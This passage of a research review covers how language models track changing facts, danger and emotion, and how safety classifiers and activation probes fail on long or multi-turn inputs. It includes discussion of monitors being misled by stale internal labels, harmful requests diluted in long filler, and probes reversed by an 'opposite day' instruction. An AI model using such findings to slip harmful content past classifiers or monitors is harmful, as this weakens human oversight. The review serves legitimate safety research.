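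Erasing the tag at the object's name in early layers made the model include the removed object in its answer again. Erasing it at the box number had no effect. The researchers also tried erasing it over many layers at once and pushing the activation towards "there", without success. The model therefore uses the copy of the tag at the object's name rather than the more accurate copy at the box number.

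Word order may explain part of this. In all of these texts, the object comes before the box, so when the model processes "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", it hasn't reached the box number. It can look up where the jar was earlier, but it can't yet check whether that box is the one in the sentence. "From Box 2, remove the jar" would at least make a box-specific tag possible at "jar". The researchers deliberately used one order throughout, so their results don't show whether the other order would help.

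The copies also differ in reliability. At the box number, the probes became steadily less accurate with each further operation, while at the object's name they stayed fairly stable. (They were almost perfect there once the researchers excluded sentences about moving objects, in which the object's name comes before the text shows which box is losing it and which is gaining it.) Llama-3.1-70B showed the same difference. The tag for the tenth operation is weaker from the start than the tag for the first, since an old tag can't fade as the text goes on. The box-specific information, which the model would need to remove things properly, therefore becomes unreliable in a text with many operations.

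### Three predicted mistakes

In the original box task, no two objects have the same name, so when the text removes an object from one box, a model can always get the correct answer by deleting it from every box, without connecting the removal to a particular box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which that shortcut should fail, and counted how often the models left out an object they should have named.

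| What the text says | What the model should say | CodeLlama-13B leaves it out | Llama-3.1-70B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 holds the hat | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and a pill in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 holds a pill | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is in Box 1. Remove it, then put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 holds the peach | 62% | 1% |

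The hat is the least convincing case, despite the high rates. Someone who reads "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 might well assume that the writer got the number wrong and take the hat out of Box 3, but this explanation doesn't apply to the two pills.

Erasing the tag at the object's name corrected 66 per cent of CodeLlama-13B's mistakes with the hat and 73 per cent of those with the pills, which supports the explanation. It corrected only 24 per cent of the mistakes with the peach, where the model also has to represent that the peach went back after it came out. Erasing a tag can't supply that information. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this mistake, so it must use the order of events in some way. Removal in the larger model must therefore involve more than a tag that suppresses a word wherever it occurs.

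### Models that do keep up

Some models, such as the small Othello model, do work out the current state after every step. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained or fine-tuned others on sequences of reshuffles, such as moving the first of five objects to fourth place. After each reshuffle, the model had to output the new order of all the objects.

Even these models didn't go through the reshuffles one at a time. A series of reshuffles amounts to one big reshuffle, and it makes no difference which neighbours one combines first. The models exploited this by merging neighbouring groups in each layer:

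number of reshuffles combined after layer *l* = 2^*l*

One layer is enough for two reshuffles, two layers for four and three for eight. Some models first worked out whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, a shortcut that rules out half of the possible orders. Li and colleagues found no evidence of strict step-by-step simulation in models with or without this shortcut. But the models did arrive at the full current order at every step, as a running record requires.

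Tang and colleagues think their own results differ mainly because their texts name the objects. "Remove the peach from Box 1" is informative by itself, but "move whatever is first to fourth place" is informative about the peach only if you know where it is. This can't be the whole explanation, because the sentence in the swap experiments named only the boxes and the models still didn't work out the contents until they were asked. The training probably matters more. Li and colleagues' models had to report the state after every action, so they needed it constantly. A model trained on ordinary text seldom has to list the contents of seven boxes, and may only need facts it can combine later.

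### If the changing thing is dangerous

All the objects in these experiments were harmless, so any conclusion about danger is an inference. The simplest implication is that a model could warn about the wrong jar. CodeLlama-13B attached removal to the word "pill" rather than to the specific pill in Box 0. If a model attached danger to the word "jar" in the same way, someone who asked about the jar of sugar would get a warning about poison. Word order might affect this, as it did with removal.

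The opposite mistake, treating a dangerous jar as safe, is worse. Suppose there is rat poison in the blue jar and in a tin under the sink, and the text says that the poison under the sink was thrown away. This has the same form as the example of the two pills. If the model applies the removal to all the poison, it may treat the blue jar as empty and approve the cake. If someone later refills an emptied jar with poison, a model like CodeLlama-13B might still treat the poison as gone, though the result for the peach suggests that a larger model would recognize that the poison is back.

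"The poison was thrown away" might also leave the danger signal in place. The experiments show that a remove tag makes the model less likely to *name* an object as the contents of a box, but not that it weakens anything else the object's name brings with it, such as an association with toxicity. A model could correctly say that the blue jar is empty while a context-wide signal from page one still pushed it towards refusing. Some lasting caution would be sensible, since a jar that held rat poison isn't safe for sugar until someone has washed it, and perhaps not even then. A model that handled this well would have to remove the poison from the jar's contents but keep the fact that the jar had held it.

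The swap experiments also suggest how a monitor could be misled. After the swap, the model still found each object where the text had first mentioned it, then corrected for the swap when it answered. If the text swaps the contents of the two jars, the label at "rat poison" may therefore keep matching the blue jar for the rest of the text. A monitor that read this label would name the wrong jar even though the model gave the right advice. Liu's results suggest that a monitor might avoid this error by detecting each change as it happens and keeping the record itself.

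### Tests in which a danger goes away

Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *DailySafe*, came closest to testing this with real hazards. They took 60 everyday conversations with images and edited one earlier user message to either keep or remove a risk. In one, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. The final request was identical in both versions. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K3 went along with the user's plan in 3 to 17 per cent of trials when the risk was present, and in 71 to 85 per cent when it was absent.

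The models were clearly responding to the particular fact and not just to a worrying topic, which counts against a purely context-wide signal. In the safe version, they still objected, asked a question or gave an unclear answer in 15 to 29 per cent of trials. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) reports a similar result in video. Editing the hazard out of clips reduced warnings just before the moment of impact by 16 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, but did not eliminate them.

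In both cases, however, the safe version never contained the danger, so the model had nothing to clear. In one conversation from Deng and colleagues' main test, a model did drop a warning, but for a bad reason. It had pointed out that the ball on a car's tow bar was too small for the trailer. The user then closed the latch and put the pin through, which left the ball too small, and the model declared the trailer ready to go.

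The evidence on facts that a user states and then explicitly withdraws comes from neutral tasks. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority, and all the models chose B. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly switched 93.1 per cent of the time. When B had the highest score and was still the right choice, they stayed with B only 46.7 per cent of the time. This rose to 74.5 per cent when the models wrote out brief reasoning. In some of that reasoning, they left B out and compared only the other two candidates' scores.

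Something similar could happen if there were two reasons to avoid the blue jar, say a cracked rim and the rat poison. A model told that the rim was fine might then treat the jar as safe, despite the poison.

Texts often only imply that a danger has gone. For example, a text may say that the exterminators took all their things with them, without mentioning the poison. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested implied changes with 400 scenarios about a user's life. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg, and then asks for a commuting plan. The best model answered 55.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Models often retrieved the newer fact but still gave advice that suited the old one. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem where the facts did involve danger. Agents operating a computer often recognised a hazard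 when asked about the relevant screens, yet still made the booking that created it.

No published experiment seems to have tracked what happens inside a model when a text introduces a danger and later removes it. A simple experiment would compare two nearly identical versions of the kitchen text, one in which someone throws away the rat poison and one in which someone throws away the sugar. If the model keeps a running record, its danger signal at later mentions of what is in the blue jar should fall only in the first version. If the signal falls in both, the model is responding to the act of throwing something away, regardless of what it was. If the signal falls in neither, but the model's advice about the cake is right each time, the model makes the correction only when asked.

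## Evidence from sentiment and emotion

Most experiments on binding and tracking used neutral properties. Sentiment and emotion are closer to danger because they are also evaluations, which a text can state outright or leave the reader to infer, and they can apply to one character and not another in the same scene. If John hates parties and Mark loves them, a model can't predict how John will take an invitation from a general impression of mixed feelings. It needs a mark for John's dislike, equivalent to a harm mark.

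### A direction for sentiment

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters represent whether a text is positive or negative. These models are small and old by current standards. The researchers generated one-line film reviews and looked for a direction in the models' activations that separates positive adjectives from negative ones. Five methods gave similar directions.

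They then took pairs of phrases from real reviews, one positive and one negative, and swapped only the activations' values along one direction. The best direction, which they had trained to change the model's output, reversed Pythia-1.4b's prediction in 53.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for a random direction. The difference-in-means direction, which much of the research on harmfulness relies on, reversed it in only 17.4 per cent. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a single direction may also miss part of what a model represents, because tone and intended audience affect sentiment.

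The direction responds to more than individual words. In phrases like "don't doubt", the value at "doubt" usually moved from the negative to the positive side as GPT2-small processed it.

### Storage at commas and full stops

Tigges and colleagues found that when models classify a review's sentiment, they attend directly from the last token to words like "horrible". They found that models also gather sentiment information at tokens in between that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas, full stops and some nouns. The researchers call this second process *summarization*.

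In the most relevant case, a typical story says that John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. It stops at "John feels very", and the researchers compare the model's scores for "nervous" and "excited". In Pythia-2.8b, certain attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties". These heads tended to write information from there to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads read it to produce the answer. So information about John's dislike reached a later mention of John before the model answered, as a copied mark requires. That mention repeats his name, though, so it isn't an indirect reference.

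To measure how much the commas matter, the researchers replaced attention's value vectors with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They held the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend less to the altered commas. Replacing the values for the whole phrases, commas included, lowered the difference between the two scores by 75 per cent. Replacing only the values for the words before the commas, which state the preference, lowered it by 38 per cent, and replacing only those for the commas lowered it by about as much, 37 per cent.

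Next, they put irrelevant text after each preference, such as a sentence about John's red hat, and computed

ratio = effect of patching the full stops / effect of patching the words before them

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 irrelevant tokens, the full stops mattered more than the words they followed. Later text can't alter the full stops' activations, so the change was in how much later tokens used them. We can't tell from the ratio whether the full stops became more important or the words became less important. 22 tokens is also only about one sentence, which is too short to assume the trend continues over pages of recipes.

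If it does continue, the full stop after "The blue jar holds rat poison" could be a better place to look for a harm mark than the word "poison". The full stop comes after both the jar and its contents, so its token could carry the whole fact whichever one the sentence mentions first.

Pythia-2.8b also used sentiment information at commas when classifying real reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that had at least one comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent, a drop nearly half as large.

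Later work suggests that models differ greatly in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models on short logic puzzles, then set some of their activations to zero to find the layers where punctuation is necessary (accuracy collapses without it) and sufficient (accuracy holds when only punctuation is kept). Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. Even in GPT-2, the result in the last layers depended largely on the question mark that ends the puzzle. A model has to gather information near the end of the prompt anyway, so the result in those layers is weak evidence that models store information at earlier full stops.

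Logic puzzles may also differ from sentiment in this respect. But *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting commas, articles and other minor tokens lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and of long texts, even when the deleted tokens were all irrelevant.

### Does an emotion persist?

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed components that vary a lot in emotionally neutral text. Each resulting *emotion vector* is a direction for one emotion, such as "calm" or "terrified".

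These vectors affect what the model does. In one experiment, the model repeatedly chose between two activities from a set of 64, and the researchers added an emotion vector only at the words for half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Goel and colleagues similarly strengthened a harm feature on the wrong answer option. In both cases, changing an evaluation at the words for one thing changed how the model treated that thing relative to others.

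The vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to produce. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The vectors' values at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with their values at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The values at the colon predicted the emotion of the reply better (correlation 0.87) than the values at the end of the message did (0.59).

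Some of the earlier context does carry over. In another test, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the "happy" vector differed slightly between the two versions throughout the party description, then strongly at the colon. The lasting difference resembles a context-wide signal, since it appears at words about the party and the music as well as at words about the couple.

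Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal that would show a character's emotion at every token, even where the emotion wasn't relevant. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. It chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of new dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. On ordinary documents, however, the passages with the highest scores had little to do with emotion, so the researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They conclude that if the model has a lasting record of a character's emotion, the record is either nonlinear or, as a stored mark would be, implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens, from which attention can retrieve it.

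In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes to identify a user's original emotion from activations in the model's reply, and could still detect it hundreds of tokens later. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy faded quickly. But a model that answers an angry user may keep a soothing tone for several paragraphs, and a probe could detect the anger from that tone. Similarly, a reply full of warnings could trigger a probe for danger even if the model had stopped using the original fact that something was poisonous.

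### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues studied how the model separates two people's emotions, using dialogues between a human and an assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. They computed one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two sets were nearly orthogonal. Within each set, it made little difference whether the emotion belonged to the human or the assistant, and the pattern was the same when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2".

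The model therefore separates the emotions by conversational role rather than by identity. When the turn passes from the user to the assistant, the model switches to the other set of directions to represent the user's anger. This arrangement has no obvious counterpart in the kitchen, because jars have no conversational roles, and two roles would not be enough to distinguish three jars.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the question about the jars than any other research on emotion. The researchers wrote 16 short texts that give two people different emotions and then mention both people again. For example, a text might say that one woman is furious and her friend is calm, and later refer to the friend as "her". When a text mentioned a person again, the vector for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's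 emotion stayed low.

A context-wide signal can't easily explain this, because it would raise both vectors at both mentions. Instead, the model seems to retrieve a copied mark when it reaches an indirect reference, before anyone asks a question. This also fits the failed search for a lasting signal, since the model can look up the emotion each time it becomes relevant.

This evidence calls for caution. The texts named the emotions, and the later mentions came in the next statement. The researchers measured the vectors at those mentions but did not alter them to see whether the model's answers would change. If information about "calm" reaches "her" only in later layers, it may also arrive too late for the model to use, like the bridge entities that Biran and colleagues studied.

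*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the method on Gemma 2 27B, a model that had not been trained as an assistant. The emotion vectors again differed mainly in how positive or negative the emotions were, as they did for two smaller models in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026). Hollowell did not test whether the vectors reappear when the text mentions a person again.

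Hollowell found a problem that would affect such a test. Across 47,274 documents, 90 of the 171 vectors peaked at a number, punctuation mark, space or function word, and random directions did so even more often. Thirty-six of the vectors peaked at the digit in an anonymised name such as "NAME_1". That could mean that the model gathers emotions at people's names, or merely that these odd tokens produce extreme values. The vectors reliably picked out emotional passages, but the highest single token was a poor guide to where in the passage the emotion was. A high danger reading at "it" would be similarly hard to interpret without comparing it to the reading at "it" in a matched text where the word refers to the sugar.

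### Emotion without emotion words

If a text contains the word "devastated", a probe for sadness may be detecting the word rather than the situation. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this with 96 passages that cover eight emotions but contain no emotion words. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate, a photograph and a small urn. Keeman ran these and 96 neutral passages through six Llama and Gemma models of one to nine billion parameters.

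Probes distinguished emotional from neutral passages almost perfectly in every model, and could do so within the first 40 per cent of the layers. Vividness alone doesn't explain this, because the probe gave 24 equally detailed but neutral stories an average probability of 4 per cent of being emotional, compared with 99.9 per cent for the emotional passages.

Identifying the particular emotion was harder. On a scale where guessing scores 50, probes reached at least 99.9 on ordinary texts with emotion words and 93.3 to 98.9 on the passages without them. The drop was largest in the one-billion-parameter models. Keeman concludes that models detect emotional significance separately from identifying the specific emotion.

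Keeman also offers an activation patching result as evidence for this separation, but it is hard to interpret. Transplanting activations from a text about one emotion into a passage about another succeeded in all 17 pairs, which Keeman takes to mean that only a general signal of significance was transferred. But the paper defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the *source* text, which would suggest that the particular emotion was transferred too.

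The probing results are more convincing, though Keeman wrote all the passages and no independent panel checked them. The prompts also asked the model to classify the emotion, so the results don't show what it would have represented without being asked. If danger works similarly, a model might detect a hazard in "the jar the exterminator left behind, which the mice no longer go near" without the word "poison", but represent less precisely what kind of hazard it is. That wouldn't show whether the model tracks which of two jars is hazardous, and Keeman's passages don't test whether it tracks which of two people feels an emotion.

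Sofroniew and colleagues give an example involving danger itself, in which a cheerful user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller, and says the pain has gone. The larger dose is life-threatening. Early layers showed no systematic difference in emotion at the digit that differs. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was higher for the larger dose, even while the model was still processing the user's happy words. The vector can't have been tracking the user's stated mood, so it presumably reflected the danger, which the model had to infer from the drug and dose together.

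However, the difference was greatest at the colon before the reply, where the model was probably already producing an alarmed tone for its response. Because the text contained only one dangerous thing, the experiment also can't distinguish a representation of danger tied to the tablets from a general signal that the context contains danger.

### How far the analogy goes

Reading an emotion or a danger from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that information. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models. Probes using only the values along these directions classified tweets as positive or negative with about 90 per cent accuracy. But removing the directions at one layer reduced the models' accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random parts of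 the activations of matched size. Tigges and colleagues found a much larger effect, but they removed their direction at every layer and had chosen it for its influence on the output.

The way models retrieve emotions at later mentions is probably some evidence about how they handle danger. Models learn about both from ordinary text, and attention could bring either one to a pronoun by the same route. But a person's mood affects much of what they say and do next, so retrieving it at each mention helps a model predict the text. A jar's toxicity matters less often. Knowing it helps after "she reached for the first jar and", but hardly helps after "the first jar was slightly taller than". If models retrieve danger only when it is relevant to the coming words, as Sofroniew and colleagues found for emotion, the mark could be present at one mention of the jar and absent at the next. A researcher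 who tested only sentences like the one about height would wrongly conclude that the model had no mark.

Fear is also a poor proxy for harmfulness. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that shifting a model's activations towards calmer emotions makes it refuse more, while shifting them towards more intense emotions makes it refuse less. This is the opposite of what we would expect if refusals came from something like alarm at a dangerous request.

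Safety training is probably the biggest difference. Developers train assistants directly on harmful requests, whereas the emotion vectors seem to come largely from the first stage of training. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's preferences among the 64 activities were very similar before and after its later training, except that its preference for the unsafe and misaligned activities was consistently weaker afterward. Safety training might make danger more prominent than sadness at every mention. Or it might mainly strengthen the response to the request as a whole, so a model that correctly retrieves "harmless" at "the second jar" still refuses because the text mentions poison elsewhere.

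## What length and conversation do to the signal

Sofroniew and colleagues saw a person's emotion return at the next mention of that person, one statement later. In the kitchen text, the next mention of the jar may come forty pages later, or after a long conversation with the user. Suppose a probe for danger reads high at "the first jar" when the phrase comes soon after the opening lines, but near zero when it comes forty pages later. At least three failures could explain the drop.

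At the later mention, the model may fail to retrieve the information still present at "rat poison". It may retrieve that information mixed with so much from the rest of the text that the danger is only a small part of the result (*dilution*). Or it may retrieve the information in full, but in a form the probe can't read, because the direction the probe learned from short texts no longer represents the same thing. In that last case, the model could still give good advice about the cake while the probe detected nothing.

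Retrieval failure and dilution both happen in attention, where the weights have to sum to one. If *n* tokens about the poison each get *r* times as much weight as an ordinary token, and there are *m* ordinary tokens, then

share of attention on the poison = *nr* / (*nr* + *m*)

Let *n* be 10 and *r* be 100. With 1,000 ordinary tokens, the poison gets half the attention. With 99,000, it gets 1 per cent, even though the attention head picks out the poison exactly as well as before. Dilution comes from a growing *m*, whereas retrieval fails when *r* falls towards one and the head stops distinguishing the poison from the recipes. (The information can also be weak from the start, like the remove tags that Tang and colleagues found harder to read at box numbers after many operations.)

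### Finding harmful sentences in a list

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested how well three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters find harmful sentences among harmless ones. They built numbered lists from tweets and Wikipedia comments and asked the models for the numbers of the toxic, offensive or hateful sentences. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and 5 to 50 per cent of the text was harmful. They examined only the models' answers, not their activations, so a missed sentence could result from any of the problems above, or the model could have represented the harm well but left the sentence out of its answer.

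When the models judged one sentence at a time, they missed few harmful sentences but flagged far too many harmless ones. LLaMA-3 caught 98 per cent of the toxic comments, but it called 37 per cent of all comments toxic when only 11 per cent were. When the models judged sentences in lists, the share they flagged came much closer to the true share, but they missed more of the harmful ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful but doesn't give it enough evidence to identify which ones. This loosely resembles the difference between a context-wide signal and a harm mark. The parallel is loose because a model might get the number roughly right just because it tends to keep its lists short.

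To test dilution, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. The models then found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they flagged were harmless. The second effect would occur even if the models judged each sentence as before, since more harmless sentences mean more opportunities for false alarms. The missed sentences are therefore better evidence that dilution changed the models' judgments.

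The position of the harmful sentences also mattered. In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally did best when these sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last third, although Mistral sometimes did slightly better with the middle than the beginning. The weak results for the last third are a little surprising, since the models had read that text most recently. But they had to give the numbers in ascending order, so a model that stopped its list early would have missed the harmful sentences near the end.

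Explicitly harmful sentences were easier to find than implicitly harmful ones. Length doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5 also caught 87 per cent of explicitly offensive sentences and only 59 per cent of implicitly offensive ones when it judged them one at a time. The comparison within lists used only one length, so we don't know whether longer text hurts the detection of implicit harm ("the jar the mice no longer go near") more than the detection of explicit harm ("rat poison").

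### Dilution or sheer length

Adding harmless sentences dilutes the harmful ones and also makes the input longer. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated these effects by testing 15 safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, in two conditions. In one, a single unsafe passage sat among harmless Wikipedia text. In the other, copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole input, so nothing diluted it. The table gives the average share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught.

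| Text | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage among harmless text | 76% | 25% |
| The unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85% | 68% |

Dilution seems to account for most of the loss, but the comparison may understate the effect of length because repeating a passage also gives a classifier many chances to detect it. The models varied widely. WildGuard-7B fell from 86 per cent to almost zero, partly because its answers stopped following the required format, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84 to 69 per cent. Accuracy on safe texts hardly changed on average, so the classifiers mostly became more likely to label any text safe.

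Chen and colleagues then looked inside six of the classifiers, at the last token before the verdict. Between the shortest and longest texts, the attention from that token to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five, a fairly small drop given that the longest texts were 128 times as long as the shortest. The score for "unsafe" also fell relative to the score for "safe".

It held up because of a small set of attention heads, mostly 40 to 70 per cent of the way through the layers. For each head, the researchers divided the attention per token on the unsafe passage by the attention per token on the filler to get the *r* in the formula above. In these heads, *r* stayed well above one at every length, so they still distinguished the unsafe passage from the filler, and the problem was dilution more than failed retrieval. Largely the same heads attended to the passage in the ordinary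 language models that developers had turned into the classifiers, and safety training had strengthened those heads without creating a new route.

To check whether the loss of attention mattered, Chen and colleagues hid all the filler from the classifiers. In texts of 8,000 words and more, this raised the share of unsafe texts caught from 47.8 to 70.2 per cent. When they showed the classifiers the same amount of random filler instead of the unsafe passage, the share fell to 24.0 per cent, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the text. But the classifiers flagged that 24.0 per cent with the unsafe passage hidden, so some of their detections in long texts may have had nothing to do with the passage.

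The researchers also left the filler visible and multiplied the last token's attention to the passage by eight, in the selected heads only. This added 6.4 percentage points, much less than hiding the filler did. Perhaps other tokens matter too. A full stop or a later noun that gathers information about the passage also has to attend to it through the filler, and boosting only the last token's attention doesn't change those earlier steps.

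The classifiers were also better at catching passages at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle, much as models retrieve the first and last groups in a list more reliably than those in the middle. For users' prompts, the gap grew from 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,000. Mentioning poison in the opening lines, as the kitchen text does, is therefore an easier test than mentioning it on page twenty of forty would be.

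The filler's topic had a smaller effect. Classifiers caught 2 to 4 percentage points more when it was similar to the topic of the unsafe passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps a general sense of risk active. If so, a context-wide signal could last longer through pages about pest control than through pages of recipes, and a test that used only one kind of filler would misrepresent how long the signal lasts.

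Their main remedy is to cut a long text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, classify each piece, and call the text unsafe if any piece is. On texts of 32,768 words, this raised the average F1 score from 40 to 79. It wouldn't help with the cake example, because cutting the text would separate the question from the information that makes it dangerous. One piece would say that the blue jar holds rat poison, which is an ordinary fact, and another would ask about the first jar without saying what is in it.

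### Dilution in the probe

A probe can miss a signal that is still present in the model. A probe usually scores each token, so researchers have to *pool* the scores into one to classify a whole text. The obvious way is to average them. Suppose 20 tokens score 10 and all the others score −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is 1.2, which is on the harmful side of zero. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, even though the 20 harmful tokens still score 10.

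In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how much this matters in practice. They wanted to use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts in which a harmful request came before, after or within a very large amount of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

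| How the probe pools its scores | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average weighted by learned attention, with training on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

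Probing a plain average of the activations missed nearly everything harmful in long prompts. When the harmful request came first, the code after it couldn't change the request's activations, so the averaging must have lost the signal. Weighting the average by attention helped only a little. The probe's attention weights also have to sum to one, so they can be diluted in the same way as the model's own.

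Gemini 2.5 Flash itself could still find the requests in long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues asked it to classify the prompts, it missed 6.1 per cent of the long ones and 8.6 per cent of the short ones. This isn't a perfect comparison with the probes, because the instruction to look for harmful requests came before the text and may have affected how the model processed it. But no instruction would have let the model do this if it had lost the request among 900,000 tokens of code. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did much worse with length, missing 11.4 per cent of the short prompts and 55.4 per cent of the long ones.

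Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids dilution, but it makes false alarms more likely as a text gets longer. If each token has a small chance *p* of a misleadingly high score, and the tokens are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 0.1 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 59 per cent for 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but one probe that used the highest-scoring tokens did raise false alarms on 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts. Averaging the scores within windows of ten tokens and then taking the highest average smooths out most of the isolated spikes. A probe that did this nearly matched the one trained on long prompts, which had cost 22 times as much to train.

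In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes often raise false alarms over dangerous-sounding scientific terms in harmless expert discussions, because a few high-scoring tokens dominate the result. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so one spike isn't enough to trigger it. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless exchanges, it improved the detection rate by 35.55 per cent over an earlier probe that relied more heavily on the top scores. The advantage was clear on exchanges of about 3,000 tokens and small on a more general set of exchanges of about 300 tokens.

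Requiring several windows to agree makes good sense for detecting harmful requests, but it could be the wrong approach for finding a harm mark. A single mention of rat poison in forty pages is an isolated spike, which such a probe would tend to ignore. Taking the maximum would identify a position in the text, but that position would probably be the word "poison", and the result would give no information about "the first jar" on the last page. To study harm marks, researchers would do better to keep the score for each mention instead of pooling them.

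### How long the tests were

Kramár and colleagues tested prompts close to Gemini's limit of 1,040,000 tokens. Few other studies have used texts nearly as long. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's main tests stopped at 6,000 tokens, or 0.6 per cent of that limit. They repeated one test with two of the models at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens and saw similar patterns. The longest texts that Chen and colleagues used were perhaps 43,000 tokens, or 4 per cent of the limit.

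All of these tests were about finding harmful text, which is easier than connecting it to a later mention. The texts used in experiments on binding and reference have been much shorter still. Ravulapalli and Chadha's filler, for example, was 256 tokens long. A result from a paragraph may hold for a book, but a book is several thousand times longer, and dilution alone is a reason to doubt that it does.

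### Directions that reverse

Better pooling helped less with multi-turn conversations than with long prompts. The window probe that missed 3.0 per cent of harmful requests in long prompts missed 26.3 per cent of conversations that became harmful over several turns. The training data contained only 41 such conversations, which may be enough to explain the difference. But a conversation can also change the activations in a way that makes a probe fail.

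Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3, mainly in the version with 27 billion parameters. They wrote yes/no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question followed by "Yes" and, separately, by "No". From the activations at the answer, they trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If φ is the probe's score for a question *q* followed by an answer, then

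margin = sum over all questions of [φ(*q*, correct answer) − φ(*q*, incorrect answer)]

If "No" scores 3 for the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. A negative margin therefore means the probe now rates incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones.

The margin became negative after only one instruction and two examples. A user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. The probe had worked almost perfectly without any conversation, but it now gave reversed results. A probe for whether answers to ethical questions were right also reversed, and both effects appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B.

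The probes may have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one, rather than truth or ethics. The early refusal experiments had the same kind of problem, because harmfulness and refusal were correlated. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on examples with and without opposite day, so it had to find a direction that worked in both.

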